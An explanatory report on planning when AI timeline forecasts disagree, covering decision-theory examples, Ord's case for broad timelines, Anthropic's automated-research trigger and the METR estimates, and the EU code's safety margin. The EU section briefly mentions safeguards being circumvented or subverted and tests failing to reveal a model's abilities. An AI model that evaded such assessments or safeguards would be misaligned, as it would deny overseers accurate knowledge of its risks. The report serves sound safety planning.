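
Averaging these dates with 2027 would be a mistake. The academics were forecasting AI with general abilities, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. The academics also answered about three years before METR published its findings, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Combining the two sets of forecasts would first require a model of how long it takes to get from automated AI research to general ability, and Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about that step.

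## Planning with AI timeline models that disagree

An insurer can always be more cautious by holding a larger reserve, because holding too much reduces its income somewhat, while holding too little can ruin it. People who plan around AI timelines have no single date that is cautious to assume. If AI arrives sooner than they assumed, a five-year programme to train safety researchers may finish after AI systems have taken over the research. If it arrives later, an organisation that spent everything on an emergency in 2027 will have no money left and a reputation for false alarms. Planning for the earliest plausible date protects against the first mistake but makes the second more likely.

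A margin therefore has to help whether AI comes early or late. It can be lead time, which means having safeguards ready some months before anyone expects to need them. It can also be spare capacity, such as money or staff not yet committed to a project, or a commitment that is easy to reverse, such as a one-year grant instead of a five-year one.

Anthropic took two such steps in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It can lift that pause at any time. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That delay adds lead time.

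### Dividing effort between early and late AI

In this invented example, an organisation divides its effort between two kinds of work. Quick work, such as testing models that companies are about to release, brings benefits within a year. Slow work, such as building a new research field, takes more than five years to do so. "Early" means AI transforms the world within five years.

| Value of putting in all the effort | AI comes early | AI comes late |
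|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 3 | 1 |
| Slow work | 0 | 2.5 |

If a share x of the effort goes into quick work, the plan is worth 3x if AI comes early and 2.5 − 1.5x if it comes late. The regrets are 3 − 3x and 1.5x, which are equal when x is two thirds, so minimax regret puts two thirds of the effort into quick work. Maximising the worst outcome puts five ninths of the effort into quick work, because the plan is then worth 1.67 in both cases.

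To maximise expected value, a planner needs a probability w that AI comes early. Moving one unit of effort from slow to quick work gains 3 if AI is early and loses 1.5 if it is late, so the move raises expected value when 3w > 1.5(1 − w), or w > 1/3. The planner should therefore put all effort into quick work if w is above 1/3 and all of it into slow work if w is below 1/3.

That is an uncomfortable result, since published forecasts fall on both sides of one third. It also depends on the assumption that the last hour of quick work is as useful as the first. Usually the best projects get done first. Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort achieves twice as much. The plan is then worth 3√x if AI is early and √x + 2.5√(1 − x) if it is late, and the best share of quick work is

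x = a² / (a² + b²), where a = 1 + 2w and b = 2.5(1 − w)

| Probability that AI comes early | Best share of quick work, constant returns | Best share of quick work, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 33% | any | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 70% | 100% | 91% |

With diminishing returns, a split is best at every probability in the table, and a mistaken probability does less damage. If the right probability is 20% but the organisation acts on 50%, it loses 8% of the achievable value, compared with 30% under constant returns. The rules that need no probability give almost the same results as before, with 70% for minimax regret and 61% for the best worst case.

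A flexible option can be better than any split. Suppose training staff to switch between projects is worth 2 to the organisation whether AI is early or late. In hindsight, another choice would always have been better, by 1 if AI is early and by 0.5 if it is late. But with constant returns, training flexible staff has the highest expected value for any probability of early AI between 20% and 50%, so people whose estimates differ within that range can agree on it.

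### Broad, short and long timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay written for Forethought in 2026 before that November's revisions, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses "transformative" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

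To show how little a single date conveys, Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts into US presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

He warns against picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since that probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

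Ord accepts that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because he thinks a book needs about five years to have an impact. He then noticed that he gave transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. That figure is slightly too high, because a book that has had its full effect by year five still does less good if AI arrives in year six than in year twenty. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, the book would keep 40% of its expected value and would have to be two and a half times as good as a quick alternative to be worth writing.

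Lifland and colleagues make the strongest recent call to act on short timelines. Their November forecasts put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They don't think companies are on track to align such a system, and they expect China could probably steal the training method. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they are right about the date, most slow work will finish too late unless someone delays AI development.

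That last condition matters because the example above treats the date as fixed. Suppose other people have a one in five chance of delaying AI enough to turn the early case into the late one. In the early case, quick work is now worth 2.6 on average and slow work 0.5, so the probability of the early case needed to justify quick work rises from 33% to 42%. An organisation that expects a campaign for a pause to have some success therefore has more reason to keep slow work going.

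AI safety and governance are neglected, which is another reason to act soon. Ord expects more people to work on them later, so each person's direct work is more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. This is why someone whose median timeline is long might still prefer work that finishes soon.

But neglect can also be a reason to choose slow work, depending on what everyone else is doing. With diminishing returns and an even chance of early AI, the whole field should put 72% of its effort into quick work. If it already puts 90% into quick work, an extra hour of slow work is worth nearly twice as much as one of quick work. Ord isn't sure how the field actually divides its effort, and nobody seems to have good figures.

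The case for long-term investment is strongest for projects that compound. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that the result is thousands of times what he would have achieved alone. AI governance was an obscure idea when Allan Dafoe described it to Ord ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. If slow work in the example were worth 5 in the late case instead of 2.5, the organisation should prefer it unless the probability of early AI were above 57%. However, Giving What We Can and AI governance are successes picked in hindsight, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

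Ord advises that long-term projects to prepare for late AI should not depend on the details of today's politics, since by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different government and perhaps a war over Taiwan. He also warns against publicly naming a year for AI's arrival, because if it does not arrive by then, people may dismiss the whole concern, including the parts that were right.

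### Triggers named in advance

An organisation that can't decide whether to plan for early or late AI can start with a modest plan and decide now what evidence would make it change course. In the example with constant returns and a one in three chance of early AI, committing immediately is worth 1.67 on average. If the organisation could first see an indicator that is right 80% of the time, the average would rise to 2.27, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than about a quarter of the plan's value. With an indicator that is right 60% of the time, the limit falls to about a tenth. The organisation can reduce the loss by working in the meantime on whatever it would do in either case.

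Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a trigger of this kind. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI. The baseline is the faster of the rate it would expect and the best rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the acceleration. The policy ties this threshold to measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and external review.

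It was hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

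No one can measure progress precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2. If the 1.97 estimate had the same proportional error as METR's later one, whose 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that wants a 90% chance of noticing when the true rate reaches 2 would have to act once its estimate reached about 1.6. It would then raise a false alarm about 8% of the time when the true rate was 1.3. A company can calculate this margin for estimation error, but it can't calculate one for the choice of method, which affected METR's later estimate even more.

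Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true. Acting on expected progress gives a company more lead time than waiting for proof, but it makes the trigger depend on a forecast.

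Tying a plan's triggers to a forecasting model's latest date is a serious problem when the model has just failed. A plan tied to the median date of the AI Futures Project's model would have been relaxed after the December 2025 revision and tightened again within a year. Triggers should therefore refer to things people can observe, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes.

A failed prediction can also be a trigger. A planner might decide in advance to stop relying on a model's dates if an important observation falls in a range the model gave less than a 5% chance, as happened in November. The planner should choose only one or two observations for this, because with 20 independent ones, even a correct model would set off the trigger 64% of the time.

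The planner then has to work out which part of the model failed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to run together: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating. He made a strong update towards the first and a moderate one towards the second. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

| Link | How much stronger he now thinks it is |
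|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much |
| More labour produces more total research effort, despite limited computing power | Slightly |
| More effort produces more capable AI | A bit |

Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should change their mind more about the last link. If progress was faster without much extra labour, each unit of effort must have achieved more, unless other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, also grew faster. The November evidence therefore justifies bringing forward work that has to be ready before AI automates research. It is a weaker reason to abandon all work whose benefits would come afterwards.

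Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A trigger tied to a particular test may therefore stop working just when it matters. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. A trigger that mentioned only full automation would not have been set off by what METR found in the autumn.

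Outsiders also have only the data that companies publish. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed signs to watch over the following three to six months, including revenue. Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first quarter, which is 81-fold growth at an annual rate. If it had doubled instead, the annual rate would have been 16-fold. Planners need several quarters of data before they reorganise their work around such a volatile indicator.

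People disagree about how firmly a trigger should bind them. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but warns that in a field that changes this fast, rigid promises can bind a company to things that don't help safety. Anthropic's policy has gone through five versions in 2026, so the concern about flexibility is practical too. One compromise is to fix the trigger and a minimum response, and to allow changes only while the indicator is well short of the trigger, because people who rewrite a rule when it is about to apply to them will struggle to show they had good reasons.

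### The safety margin in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires a margin. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

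| Uncertainty about | The code's examples |
|---|---|
| The source of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment |
| The assessment | Tests fail to bring out everything the model can do; similar assessments have been inaccurate |
| The safeguards | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them |

The code gives no number, formula or confidence level, so it is looser than the EU's rules for banks, which set a 90% target that nobody can check. The code avoids false precision, but two companies could adopt very different margins for the same model and both call them appropriate.

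A company could set its margin by working back from the time it needs to build safeguards. Suppose, in another invented example, that a score of 100 on some test marks a dangerous tier, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the necessary safeguards take nine months to build. Past tests have understated a model's ability by up to 10 points. The company should start building at a score of 63, which is a margin of 37 points. If progress doubles in speed, the margin has to grow to 64 points and the starting score falls to 36. A margin fixed at 37 points would then give the company only half the lead time it needs.

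An insurer can set its allowance for past inaccuracy at its largest past error. A company could do the same, but it has few comparable assessments, and each new model is meant to differ from earlier ones.

Other parts of the code support staged plans. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give a range or a probability distribution. They must explain their assumptions and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must also set trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute.

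Before releasing a model, a company has to tell the EU's AI Office what margin it used and under what foreseeable conditions its case for safety would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to triggers named in advance. The company must also reassess its whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. The AI Futures Project's August forecast lasted less than three months, so the early reassessments may matter more than the yearly ones.

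### Using several AI risk models

The code also asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered what that might involve. It covers models of harm, such as how much AI would add to the damage from cyberattacks, not models of when AI will arrive. But the planning problem is similar, and participants broadly agreed that the field should expect to use several models instead of looking for one correct one.

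Different decisions need different models. A model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold should be reliable near that threshold and lean towards high estimates. A model for choosing between safeguards has to represent how each one works, and a low estimate may be good enough. Many current models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals are closer to lower bounds and poorly suited to setting a safety margin.

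The paper also suggests averaging several models, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging. This is harder to justify for AI risk, because weather forecasters can score their models every day, while the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, as the paper notes when discussing validation. The weights would therefore have to be equal or set by judgment, with the problems that either choice brings.

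A more useful suggestion is to compare how the models rank the options. Two models might disagree tenfold about yearly damage but agree that safeguard A is better than B, and B better than C. A planner can then choose A without weighting the models. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. They note that most current models treat their parameters as unrelated, although AI abilities tend to rise together. Two models that both make this mistake could agree on the wrong ranking.

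Timeline models often lead to different choices on the biggest question, because an early date favours quick work and a late date favours slow work. They may still lead to the same choice on smaller questions. If a project is worth more than its rival under both a 2027 date and a 2040 date, the organisation can fund it now, before settling its other disagreements.
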